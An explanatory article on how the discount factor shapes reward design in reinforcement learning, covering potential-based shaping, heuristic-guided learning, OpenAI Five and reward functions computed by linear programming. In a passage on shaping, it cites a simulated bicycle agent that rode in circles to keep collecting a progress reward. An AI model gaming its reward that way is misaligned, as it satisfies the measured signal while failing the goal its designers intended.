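# The discount factor and the reward function: how short-sighted learning moves knowledge from the agent into the reward

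## Rewards, discounting and where foresight comes from

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. How much a later reward adds to that total depends on the discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. At γ = 0.5 it adds about 0.001, and at γ = 0 it adds nothing.

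The discount factor limits which rewards a designer can use. When it is high, the designer can use an outcome reward, which is given only for the final result, such as reaching a goal or winning a game, and the agent can learn from experience which steps lead there. When it is low, the final result carries too little weight to guide the early steps. The designer then has to use a state-wise reward, which rewards good intermediate states and actions directly, and must know which ones are good. The foresight that the agent would have learned has to come instead from an engineer who writes a formula, a person who watches the agent and presses a key, annotators who compare a language model's answers, or an overseer who judges each action.

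Standard advice in the field is to reward the outcome. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis on how designers turn their intentions into rewards, adds that the designer only needs to know how to rate solutions, not how to solve the problem. The agent can therefore become more skilled than its designer, as when a program beat the best human player at Go in 2016. Both arguments assume that the agent gives the outcome some weight when it chooses its first move.

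### States, returns and values

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and the discount factor. A state describes the agent's situation, including everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and the reward function gives the number the agent receives for the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy picks an action at random with set probabilities.

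The return from a given step on is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, and it counts in full. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. With discounting, that sum becomes the expected return. If every step gives a reward of 1 and the task never ends, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). A discount factor of 0.9 therefore gives a return of 10, the same as ten undiscounted steps, and 0.99 gives a return of 100.

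That quantity, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead an agent's training reaches, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the effective horizon. It is also the average length, in steps, of a task that ends with probability 1−γ after every step. In such a task, a reward k steps ahead reaches the agent with probability γᵏ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted return of the endless task. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) sets out this interpretation, which goes back to Derman in 1970. A reward's weight falls gradually with distance, so with γ = 0.99, a reward at the effective horizon of 100 steps still keeps about 37% of its weight.

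Three further quantities rate states and actions by what they lead to. The value V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from there. The action value Q*(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The two are linked by a recursion:

Q*(s,a) = expected value of [r + γV*(s′)], and V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions a,

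where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. The advantage A*(s,a) is Q*(s,a) minus V*(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that knows Q* needs no further planning, since it can simply take the action with the highest number.

Discounting also makes these quantities easier to compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two mathematical reasons for keeping γ below 1 in tasks without an end. The return stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded, and the recursion becomes a contraction. Applying it to any two estimates of the values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so applying it repeatedly converges to the true values. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) gives a practical reason. Optimizing over very long horizons is hard, and practitioners often lower the discount factor to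 get training to converge, although this biases the solution.

Researchers traditionally treated the discount factor as part of the problem, as Tessler and Mannor (2020) point out in *Reward Tweaking*, but recent work treats it as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm. Changing this setting changes the problem that the agent solves. The task discount is the one used to judge the agent's behaviour, and the agent discount is the one the agent uses when it learns. A myopic agent has an agent discount of 0, so only the reward for the present step counts. A far-sighted agent has an agent discount near 1, or learns to maximize its average reward over an unlimited time.

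### A maze with four junctions

An agent moves through a maze with four junctions in a row, and at each one it can take the correct turn or a wrong one. At the first three junctions, the correct turn gives no reward and leads to the next junction. At the fourth, it reaches the goal and gives a reward of 1. A wrong turn at any junction gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode (the current run through the maze). The designer wants the agent to reach the goal.

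The reward for the current step is not discounted, so the goal is worth 1 at the fourth junction, γ at the third, γ² at the second and γ³ at the first. The agent compares these values with the 0.3 it can have immediately.

| Discount factor | Goal's worth at junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 | Best behaviour without any bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | right turn everywhere |
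| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | wrong turn at 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong turn at 1, 2 and 3 |

With the outcome reward alone, the agent heads for the goal from the start only if γ³ > 0.3, that is, if γ is above about 0.67. At γ = 0.9, the correct turn at the first junction has an action value of 0.729 and the wrong turn 0.3, so V* is 0.729 and the wrong turn has an advantage of −0.429. At γ = 0.5, the wrong turn has the higher value. At the second junction the agent does better to take the 0.3, because continuing to the goal is worth only 0.25. The correct turn at the first junction is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, half the value of the wrong turn.

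A discount factor of 0.67 corresponds to an effective horizon of three steps, which matches the distance from the first decision to the goal, but this is partly luck. If a wrong turn gave a reward of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.37 would be enough. If it gave 0.9, the agent would need about 0.97, a horizon of nearly thirty steps, in the same short maze. The foresight a task requires depends as much on the rewards for wrong turns as on the distance to the goal. An even smaller example by Tessler and Mannor has the same structure. One path gives a reward of 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, while the other gives nothing now and 2 at the next step. The agent takes the better path only if γ exceeds 1/3.

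Suppose the agent discount must stay at 0.5. The designer can repair the behaviour with one bonus for the correct turn at the second junction. A bonus of 0.1 fixes that junction, where going on is now worth 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, but not the first, where that value is halved to 0.175. To fix the first junction as well, half the sum of the bonus and 0.25 has to exceed 0.3, so the bonus must be greater than 0.35. The third and fourth junctions need no bonus. With a bonus at the first junction only, the agent would walk to the second and turn wrong there. Even in a maze this small, the designer has to calculate where to put the bonus and how large to make it. The thesis on reward specification lists discounting among the reasons designers find it hard to foresee the effect of changing a reward.

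If γ is above 0, the designer can also fix the problem without knowing the turns, by raising the reward at the goal. At γ = 0.5 that reward must exceed 2.4, since 2.4 × 0.125 = 0.3, and at γ = 0.1 it must exceed 300. At γ = 0 no goal reward is large enough, because the agent multiplies it by zero at the first three junctions. Each of those three right turns then needs its own bonus above 0.3, because a bonus at one junction doesn't affect the choice at another.

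Designers also reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. An agent that turns at random gets through four junctions once in sixteen attempts, and through twenty about once in a million. A far-sighted agent in a long maze may therefore go a very long time without receiving the goal's reward, although it would behave correctly once it had found the goal often enough. Intermediate rewards shorten that search. Adding them is called reward shaping, and a theorem identifies a class of them that leaves the best policy unchanged. More experience does not help a myopic agent, however, because turning the wrong way at the first junction is the best policy for its reward and discount factor.

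### How much a reward has to contain

In the maze, a far-sighted agent needs no bonus, an agent with γ = 0.5 can manage with one, and a myopic agent needs three. If the maze had a thousand junctions, the myopic agent would need 999. To place these bonuses, the designer must know the right turns, which the agent had to discover for itself under the outcome reward.

The number of entries in a reward function is a poor measure of how much the designer had to write down, though. Suppose the builder of the maze painted a green line along every right turn. One rule, a bonus of 0.4 for following green, then covers every junction, whether there are three or 999. If the builder instead tossed a coin at each of the 999 junctions and left no mark, almost certainly no description is much shorter than the full list, and the designer has to record 999 separate facts. Most tasks of interest fall between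 these extremes. With a low discount factor, the reward has to be correct in every state where the agent has a choice. How much the designer must write to achieve that depends on the regularities in the task and on whether the designer has noticed them, since the green line only helps someone who knows what it marks.

At γ = 0 a reward function can go as far as to contain a complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, came to this from the opposite direction. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from someone's behaviour what reward the person is pursuing, and they asked whether an observer can separate what people want from how well they plan. One of their constructions takes any deterministic policy π and defines a reward from it:

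R(s,a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Given a reward of 1 for the action π chooses in each state and 0 for every other action, a greedy planner reproduces the policy π exactly, because it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. At γ = 0, the term γV*(s′) drops out of the recursion, so Q*(s,a) equals R(s,a) and the best action in every state is the one with reward 1. This works for any deterministic policy, whether it plays chess at master level or loses as quickly as possible, so setting γ to 0 rules out no deterministic behaviour. The designer could also use numbers other than 1 and 0, such as the action values Q* of a far-sighted agent, as long as the wanted action has the highest number in each state.

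This construction cannot make a myopic agent choose two actions with probabilities of, say, 70% and 30%, because the agent is indifferent between actions with the same reward. Raising the discount factor can also stop the agent from following π. Armstrong and Mindermann note that π is fully optimal for its own reward, since it receives the maximum at every step, and this holds for a far-sighted agent too if its choices do not affect how long the episode lasts. In the maze, they do. For example, one policy turns the wrong way at the first junction and would turn the correct way at the other three. Following it gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. An agent with γ = 0.9 does better to disobey once, get no reward at that junction, and then receive discounted rewards of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 at the remaining three.

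Tessler and Mannor show that for any agent discount above 0, there is a time-dependent reward whose discounted sum ranks complete trajectories in the same order as their undiscounted totals. They also show that this fails at γ = 0, because only the first reward remains in the sum, so later events can't distinguish two trajectories that begin in the same way. A designer can still steer a myopic agent without such a ranking, because the reward only has to rank the right action highest in each state.

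Encoding a policy π as a reward adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the size of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. By that measure, the greedy planner and the reward built from π are together as short, up to a small constant, as any combination of planner and reward that yields π. They also repeat the common view that a reward function usually describes a task far more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task requires planning. In the maze, for example, "reward of 1 at the goal" is equally short however many junctions there are.

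However, Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. A short program with access to a map of the maze could search for the route and print all 999 bonuses, so by this measure the long list adds little information beyond the map. With a myopic agent, the designer still has to have the map and run the search.

At this extreme, reinforcement learning comes close to supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples labeled with the correct answers. Jaeger and Geiger showed this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures sorted into ten classes. They treated each picture as a state and each class as an action, with a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They trained a neural network to predict the reward of every action, and the network chose the class with the highest prediction. It was 95.4% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the same network trained with the usual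 supervised method. Each episode lasts a single step, so there is no later reward to discount, and the rewards come from labels that people had already attached to the pictures.

The discount factor determines which rewards count when training adjusts an action, but not how far ahead the trained agent looks when it chooses one. An agent trained at γ = 0 on a reward for strong chess moves may well learn to calculate many moves ahead, because this helps it find the moves that earn immediate reward. Whether such training keeps an agent from pursuing long-term aims of its own is disputed.

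## Adding an estimate of value to the reward

The calculation behind the maze bonuses works only for that maze, and a badly placed bonus can make behaviour worse. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress on the way. The agent learned to ride in circles, because part of each lap took it towards the goal and earned the reward again. Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, an agent gains by returning to a rewarded area whenever leaving it carries no penalty.

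Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to charge for leaving. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and each step from s to the next state s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At γ = 1, the agent gains as much added reward from a step to a state with a higher potential as it loses from the step back, so the added reward over any loop sums to zero. The potential can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues give methods for building one from the distance to the goal or from subgoals.

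### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops in sₙ. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything between the first state and the last cancels in this way, which leaves

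γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. If the last state has a potential of zero, shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the same. Likewise, shaping lowers the value of every action in any state s by Φ(s), so the order of the actions does not change. A task without an end has no last state, but the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) still shrinks to zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

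Grześ shows that shaping can make an agent choose the wrong final state if the potential there isn't zero. In his example, the agent can end the episode in one of two states, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of 100. The designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the wrong one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero removes the error. If the designer cuts every run off after a fixed number of steps, the state where a run stops also needs a potential of zero for that run, though it can keep its usual potential in runs that don't stop there.

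Ng and colleagues also proved that, besides applying a positive linear transformation to all rewards, adding a difference of potentials is the only change that preserves the best policy in every environment. A designer who adds some other kind of reward needs to know more about the environment to be sure that the best policy stays the same.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that keep a table of estimated action values and correct it after every step, as many learning algorithms do. One agent receives shaping rewards based on a potential. The other receives none but starts with the potential already in its table. Both make the same corrections throughout learning, so the potential is a first guess that experience later overwrites. A good guess shortens the search for the goal, while a poor one slows learning without changing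 which policy is best.

This guarantee does not help a short-sighted agent, because the policy it preserves is the wrong one. In the maze, an agent with γ = 0.5 still turns off at the first junction after shaping with γ = 0.5.

### The advantage as a reward

Of all possible potentials, the optimal value V* has a special property. If Φ = V*, the expected reward for taking action a in state s becomes

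E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a).

On average, each step earns the advantage of the action that the agent took.

Now take A*, computed with the task discount, as the reward, and train an agent on it with any agent discount γₐ. Since the best action always has an advantage of zero, an agent that acts optimally has a return of 0 at every γₐ. No policy can beat that, because no step earns more than 0, and an agent that makes a mistake can never earn back what it lost. The value of acting optimally is thus 0 in every state, and the value of a single action is

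A*(s,a) + γₐ × 0 = A*(s,a).

This does not depend on γₐ. A myopic agent and a far-sighted agent have the same action values and choose the same actions.

A far-sighted agent can go wrong if the best action earns anything other than zero. In Armstrong and Mindermann's construction it earned 1, so such an agent could gain by prolonging the episode. Subtracting a constant from A* can instead make the agent gain by ending the episode early. In the maze with a task discount of 1, the correct turn has an advantage of 0 and the wrong turn −0.7. If the designer subtracts 1 from both, a myopic agent still turns correctly, since −1 is better than −1.7. But an agent with γₐ = 0.9 turns off at the first junction, because that earns −1.7, while going all the way to the goal earns −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.439.

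However, the designer has to know V* to write down A*, and anyone who knows V* in every state has already mostly solved the task. In practice the designer guesses the potential, and the effect of a wrong guess depends on the agent discount.

### Which discount factor belongs in the shaping term

When the two discount factors differ, the designer must choose which one multiplies Φ(s′). If it is the agent discount, the terms cancel as before, and shaping preserves the short-sighted policy. Using the task discount instead leaves a remainder that can correct that policy.

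The maze shows the difference. The agent is myopic, but the task discount is 1, so each junction has a value of 1. Let Φ = 1 at each junction and Φ = 0 wherever the episode ends.

| Choice | Task discount (1) in the shaping term | Agent discount (0) in the shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turn at junctions 1 to 3 | 0 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 × 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Correct turn at junction 4 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
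| Wrong turn at any junction | 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7 | 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7 |

The agent turns correctly at every junction in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it turns the wrong way at the first three, just as it would without shaping.

The shaped reward with the task discount can be split into two parts:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [r + γₐΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γₐ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed part is ordinary shaping at the agent's own discount factor and has no effect on the best policy. Only the last term adds information about later rewards that the agent would otherwise neglect. For a myopic agent that term is γΦ(s′), so the potential has to represent all later rewards. As γₐ rises towards γ, the term shrinks to zero, and so does the effect of any errors in the potential.

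Even for a myopic agent, the potential only has to rank the actions correctly, so its values do not need to be exact. In the maze, the agent turns correctly as long as the next junction has a potential above 0.3, the same threshold that the three separate bonuses had to meet.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned that last term into a training method. Their designer supplies a heuristic h, which is a guess of V*, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains with

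reward r + (1−λ)γE[h(s′)] and agent discount λγ.

Since γ − λγ = (1−λ)γ, the added term is (γ − γₐ)Φ(s′), with h as the potential Φ. Cheng and colleagues prove that this method differs only by ordinary shaping from low-discount training on a reward shaped with the task discount. They drop the ordinary shaping so that the new values stay within the same range as the old ones, because common algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards.

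At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem and ignores the heuristic. At λ = 0 it is myopic and relies on the heuristic for everything beyond the present step. At values in between, it judges the future partly by what it has learned and partly by the designer's heuristic.

Suppose that in the maze the designer correctly guesses a value of 1 for every junction except the third, and guesses 0.2 there. At the second junction, a myopic agent compares 0.2 for going on with 0.3 for turning off, and turns off. An agent with λ = 0.5 gives half the weight to the guess and half to the true value of 1, which it has learned by going on from the third junction. Going on is then worth 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the agent correctly goes on. Any λ above 0.125 outweighs this error.

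Higher values of λ make learning slower because they lengthen the horizon. According to earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite, the number of steps an algorithm needs grows at least with the square of the horizon. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall from the optimal return into two parts. The regret is what the agent loses because it has not yet found the best policy for the modified problem, and a low λ makes it easier to reduce. The bias is what the agent loses because the modified problem differs from the original. It disappears at λ = 1, and it is zero at every λ if h equals V* or differs from V* by the same constant in all states.

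For a heuristic that is off by at most ε in any state, after the best constant correction, Cheng and colleagues bound the bias by

ε(1−λγ)²/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99, this is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. The second figure is far too high. A myopic agent misjudges the difference between two actions by at most 2γε, so it loses at most that much at each step and at most 2γε/(1−γ), or 198ε, over the whole task. Small errors in the heuristic can still cause large losses over a long task, because the agent can repeat the same mistake at every step.

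Setting h too high does more damage than setting it too low. Overestimates matter in every state the agent visits, and those states change as it learns, whereas underestimates matter only in states along the optimal path. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend heuristics that never exceed the true value, the opposite of what classical search algorithms require. When they tried a more pessimistic heuristic, however, it helped slightly on one simulated robot and hurt on two others. They note that this heuristic did not meet the conditions of their theorem.

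Cheng and colleagues show why ranking matters with a chain of ten states. The agent can go left for a small reward soon, or go right, where it takes a penalty first but does better in the long run. With the discount factor halved from 0.9 to 0.45 (λ = 0.5) and no heuristic, the agent goes left. It goes right when the heuristic is the value function of an agent that moves at random, but fails to when the heuristic is the value function of an agent that goes left. The random agent collects less reward from the starting state than the one that goes left, but its values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as V*.

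### Tests on robots and games

The main experiments used five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each method. In one task, an arm has to touch a target and receives −1 at every step until it does. The heuristic was essentially minus 100 times the distance between the tip of the arm and the target. The task discount was 0.9 and λ stayed at 0.5, so the agent discount was 0.45 and the effective horizon fell from ten steps to fewer than two. With the heuristic and the lower discount factor, the agent quickly reached the best performance. The same algorithm struggled without a heuristic, and also when it received the heuristic as a potential but kept its discount factor at 0.9.

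For the other four tasks, Cheng and colleagues built the heuristic from data. They trained an agent in the usual way, saved 50 versions of it during training, and recorded about 500,000 steps from them. They then trained a neural network on this data to predict the return from each state. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best setting was a λ of about 0.95 with a task discount of 0.999, which cut the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98, so the shorter horizon was part of the benefit. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic brought no improvement. The heuristic made learning much faster on most tasks, but the gain on HalfCheetah, a running robot, was minor, and on the swimming robot the method may have settled on a worse solution.

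The team also tested the method on 16 video games, using the same settings for all of them. It did better than the ordinary algorithm on half of the games and matched it on most of the rest. To build the heuristic for each game, the team first trained an agent for 8 million steps, as many as in the run that the heuristic was meant to speed up. An agent can therefore use the knowledge in a heuristic, but in these tests the method did not reduce the total amount of experience required.

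### Raising the discount factor during training

Cheng and colleagues designed their method to start with a low λ and raise it as the agent gains experience, so that the heuristic guides the early search but doesn't influence the final policy. In several of their best settings, however, λ stayed almost constant. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a full version of the idea, raising the agent discount linearly from 0 to the task discount while using the task discount in the shaping term throughout.

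In their task, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. The outcome reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The potential came from demonstrations and earlier practice. A demonstrator showed one route to the slot from each starting area. The robot had already practised pushing the puck up to 10 centimetres, and had learned from this to estimate how hard it is to move the puck from one position to another nearby. A position has a high potential if the robot can easily push the puck from there to a point near the end of a demonstrated route.

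At an agent discount of 0, the robot moves to wherever the potential rises most. Koprulu and colleagues prove that this leads to the goal in a finite number of steps if three conditions hold. The estimate for a nearby target must be highest at the target itself, from every position some action must raise that estimate by at least a fixed percentage, and every position must be within range of some point on a demonstrated route. The proof does not require the estimates to be accurate, but the last condition is hard to meet because the demonstrations must cover the whole space. Raising the agent discount later in training gives the agent a way to recover where the conditions fail.

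With one starting area, an agent that could replay the demonstrations succeeded in 30% of attempts on average without shaping and 99% with it. The trained agents took about 30 steps, compared with about 100 in the demonstrations. A permanently myopic agent could not have learned that a shorter route was better than the one in its potential.

The evidence for raising the discount factor is weaker. Koprulu and colleagues write that it can speed up learning substantially, but their final success rates do not show a clear benefit:

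| Setting | Shaping, fixed discount factor | Shaping, rising discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| One starting area | 88% | 69% |
| Two starting areas | 95% | 76% |
| One starting area, puck seen through a depth sensor | 93% | 95% |

These are means over ten agents without replayed demonstrations. The medians differ by at most one percentage point, so a few failed runs explain most of the gap. When the agents could also replay the demonstrations, the means with and without a rising discount factor were within one point of each other.

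### OpenAI Five

A much larger system, OpenAI Five, had already combined intermediate rewards with a rising discount factor, without a formula to connect them. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acts 7.5 times a second, so it makes roughly 20,000 decisions before the outcome is known.

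The team wrote the reward by hand at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game. A win earned 5 points. Destroying one of the enemy's outer towers earned 2.25, a barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006, while the death of a hero subtracted 1. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so much. The program also collected more reward late in the game, when heroes are stronger, so the team multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played.

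Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they state that the guarantees of that method do not apply. For example, a potential that counted a hero's gold would subtract reward when the hero spent or lost gold, and this reward did not. With a true potential, raising the discount factor to that of the task makes the intermediate rewards harmless, but it would not have done so here. The program trained to maximize a mixture of winning and the things its designers associated with winning, and they suspect that the mixture influenced its style of play.

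Over the ten months of training, Berner and colleagues raised the effective horizon from 60 to 840 seconds of game time, which corresponds to a rise in the discount factor γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. With a 60-second horizon, a win 45 minutes away has practically no weight, so the intermediate rewards have to guide almost every decision. With an 840-second horizon, the same win still has about 4% of its full weight.

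To measure the effect, Berner and colleagues took a skilled version of the program that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Versions with longer horizons won more often against the starting version. The gains shrank but continued up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. This agent already played well, and they did not expect a beginner to plan that far ahead. The last increase in the horizon was also not essential. They later trained a second program from scratch, raised its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and stopped when it was winning over 98% of its games against the original.

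In a smaller experiment, the team removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded only winning or losing. They also raised the horizon to one hour, with γ = 0.99996. At the usual horizon of 180 seconds, a result 45 minutes away would have counted for less than a millionth of its full value. The program learned much more slowly than with the full reward, but it reached a skill rating of 155. A program with hand-written rules scores about 100, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. Berner and colleagues noticed that the program played worse at the beginning of a game than near the end, where it had learned to coordinate its heroes in fights.

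## Computing the reward that needs the least lookahead

OpenAI's team chose its intermediate rewards by judgement and found a workable horizon by trial. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) shows how to calculate the reward instead. It starts from the target policy, which is the behaviour the designer wants, and defines a reward's subjective discount as the smallest γₛ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γₛ up to the task discount.

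In the maze with four junctions, the outcome reward has a subjective discount of about 0.67. It drops to 0 after adding the three bonuses that a myopic agent needs.

The subjective discount is a property of the reward, and Sowerby and colleagues train every agent at the task discount instead. They look for rewards with a low subjective discount because learning algorithms converge faster when little depends on distant rewards. Their first test used a small grid from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava, and one move in five slips sideways. They drew about 10 million random reward functions, each with a number between −1 and 1 for every square, and only about 5,000 made the target policy optimal. They trained agents on those using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. Agents learned the target policy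 much faster with some of these rewards than with others, and a low subjective discount was a reliable, though imperfect, sign of fast learning.

### The linear program

For the grid, random search found rewards with subjective discounts as low as about 0.55. To find lower ones, Sowerby and colleagues wrote a linear program, an optimization problem whose goal and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems quickly.

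The designer describes each state by a list of features, such as "goal", "lava" or "ordinary square", and the unknowns are one reward for each feature. There is one further unknown, δ, which the program makes as large as possible under four constraints:

1. At the task discount, the target action in every state is worth at least δ more than any other action.
2. The same holds at a lower discount factor γₛ, which the designer picks in advance.
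3. Every reward lies between −1 and 1.
4. δ is at least 0.01.

The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions, so δ is a lower bound on the action gap in every state. Every wrong action therefore has an advantage of −δ or lower. Without the third constraint, the program could make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up the rewards. Sowerby and colleagues added the fourth because the gap could otherwise shrink to zero as γₛ falls.

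The first two constraints are linear because the designer supplies the target policy. Given that policy and the environment's transition probabilities, the designer can calculate the discounted number of times the agent will visit states with each feature. An action's value is the sum of those counts, each multiplied by the reward for its feature. The program only has to compare taking a different action once with following the target policy throughout, because a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on it. The constraints cover only the two ends of the range of discount factors, but the definition of the subjective discount also covers every value in between.

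### A chain of 60 states

The clearest comparison of reward detail and horizon uses a row of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, the goal is at the right end, and each action moves the agent one state left or right. The task discount is 0.95. The following table lists the six rewards that Sowerby and colleagues compared and the number of separate values in each. The last column gives the effective horizon, 1/(1−γₛ), where γₛ is the subjective discount.

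| Reward | Separate values | Subjective discount | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 2 | none (gap too small) | – |
| −1 per step, 0 at the goal | 2 | 0.925 | 13.3 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 2 | 0.924 | 13.1 |
| The same, with −0.7 at 19 subgoals | 3 | 0.951 | 20.4 |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 21 | 0.823 | 5.7 |
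| A separate reward for every state | 60 | 0.213 | 1.3 |

The tradeoff is clearest in the last two rows, where the required horizon falls below six steps with 21 values and to just over one step with 60.

The figures in the first three rows depend on the threshold of 0.01. At the left end, a wrong move leaves the agent where it was and adds one step. With the step penalty, that extra step lowers the return by γ⁵⁹, which is 0.0485 at γ = 0.95 and falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.925. The correct action is still the best one at any discount factor above 0. With the goal reward alone, the difference is only 0.0024 at γ = 0.95, which is already below the threshold, although the best policy is also to go right. Unlike the maze, the chain has no reward along the way that could make a short-sighted agent stop.

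The subgoals of −0.7 give the agent an incentive to stay near them. They lie every three states, so an agent that walks on loses an average of 0.9 per step until it reaches the goal, while one that goes back and forth between a subgoal and the state beside it loses only 0.85. Walking on is better only because it eventually ends the penalties, and from the fourth state the goal is 56 steps away. At γ = 0.95, moving on from there beats stepping back to the subgoal by just 0.004, and below about 0.949 stepping back is better. With a subgoal reward of −0.6, stepping back would be better even at 0.95. This is why the subjective discount in the table, 0.951, is higher than the discount factor with which the agent learns. In training, agents learned more slowly with these subgoals than with none.

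The linear program removes the incentive to turn back by making each subgoal worth more than the one before. Agents learned significantly faster with these rising rewards than with equal ones. When every state has its own reward, the program produces a jagged profile instead of a smooth slope. An agent in state 10 chooses between states 9 and 11 and never has to compare 10 with 11, so the odd and even states can form two separate rising series, each with a wide range of rewards. All the intermediate rewards are negative, because otherwise the agent might prefer collecting them to reaching the goal.

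Giving each state its own reward value did not help by itself. Sowerby and colleagues also tried a second reward of this kind, chosen to have an action gap near zero, and agents learned much more slowly with it. The gap requirement also limits how much a detailed reward can reduce the lookahead an agent needs. In a chain of 600 states, the rewards would have to keep all the states in order within the same range from −1 to 1. That range limits how far apart the states' values can be, so no choice of rewards can give a gap of 0.01 at every step with a subjective discount below about 0.6.

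### Three numbers for a whole grid

The textbook grid seems to contradict the idea that a low discount factor requires a state-wise reward. The program had only three values to set: −0.0223 for each step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava. These values lowered the subjective discount to effectively zero, so the agent needed almost no foresight, and they also improved learning. Over 100,000 steps, agents preferred the target action 88,364 times on average, compared with 83,666 for the textbook's own rewards of −0.04, 1 and −1.

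But the action gap nearly vanishes as well. In this setup the reward depends only on the state, not on the action, so all actions have the same value at γ = 0, and the differences are tiny just above 0. On a square three moves from the goal and further from the lava, the neighbouring squares all carry the same step cost. Only the goal's reward separates a good move from a bad one there, and it has a weight of γ³, which is one millionth at γ = 0.01. No choice of three reward values between −1 and 1 could keep the gap at 0.01 on that square.

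The result therefore narrows the claim that low discount factors require state-wise rewards. An agent that could calculate values exactly would need only the three numbers at any discount factor above 0, as long as the environment contained no temptations. An agent that has to estimate values from experience may miss a difference of one millionth because its errors can be larger than that. If the task does contain a temptation, as the maze does, even an agent that calculates exactly will choose the temptation below some discount factor if it has only those three numbers.

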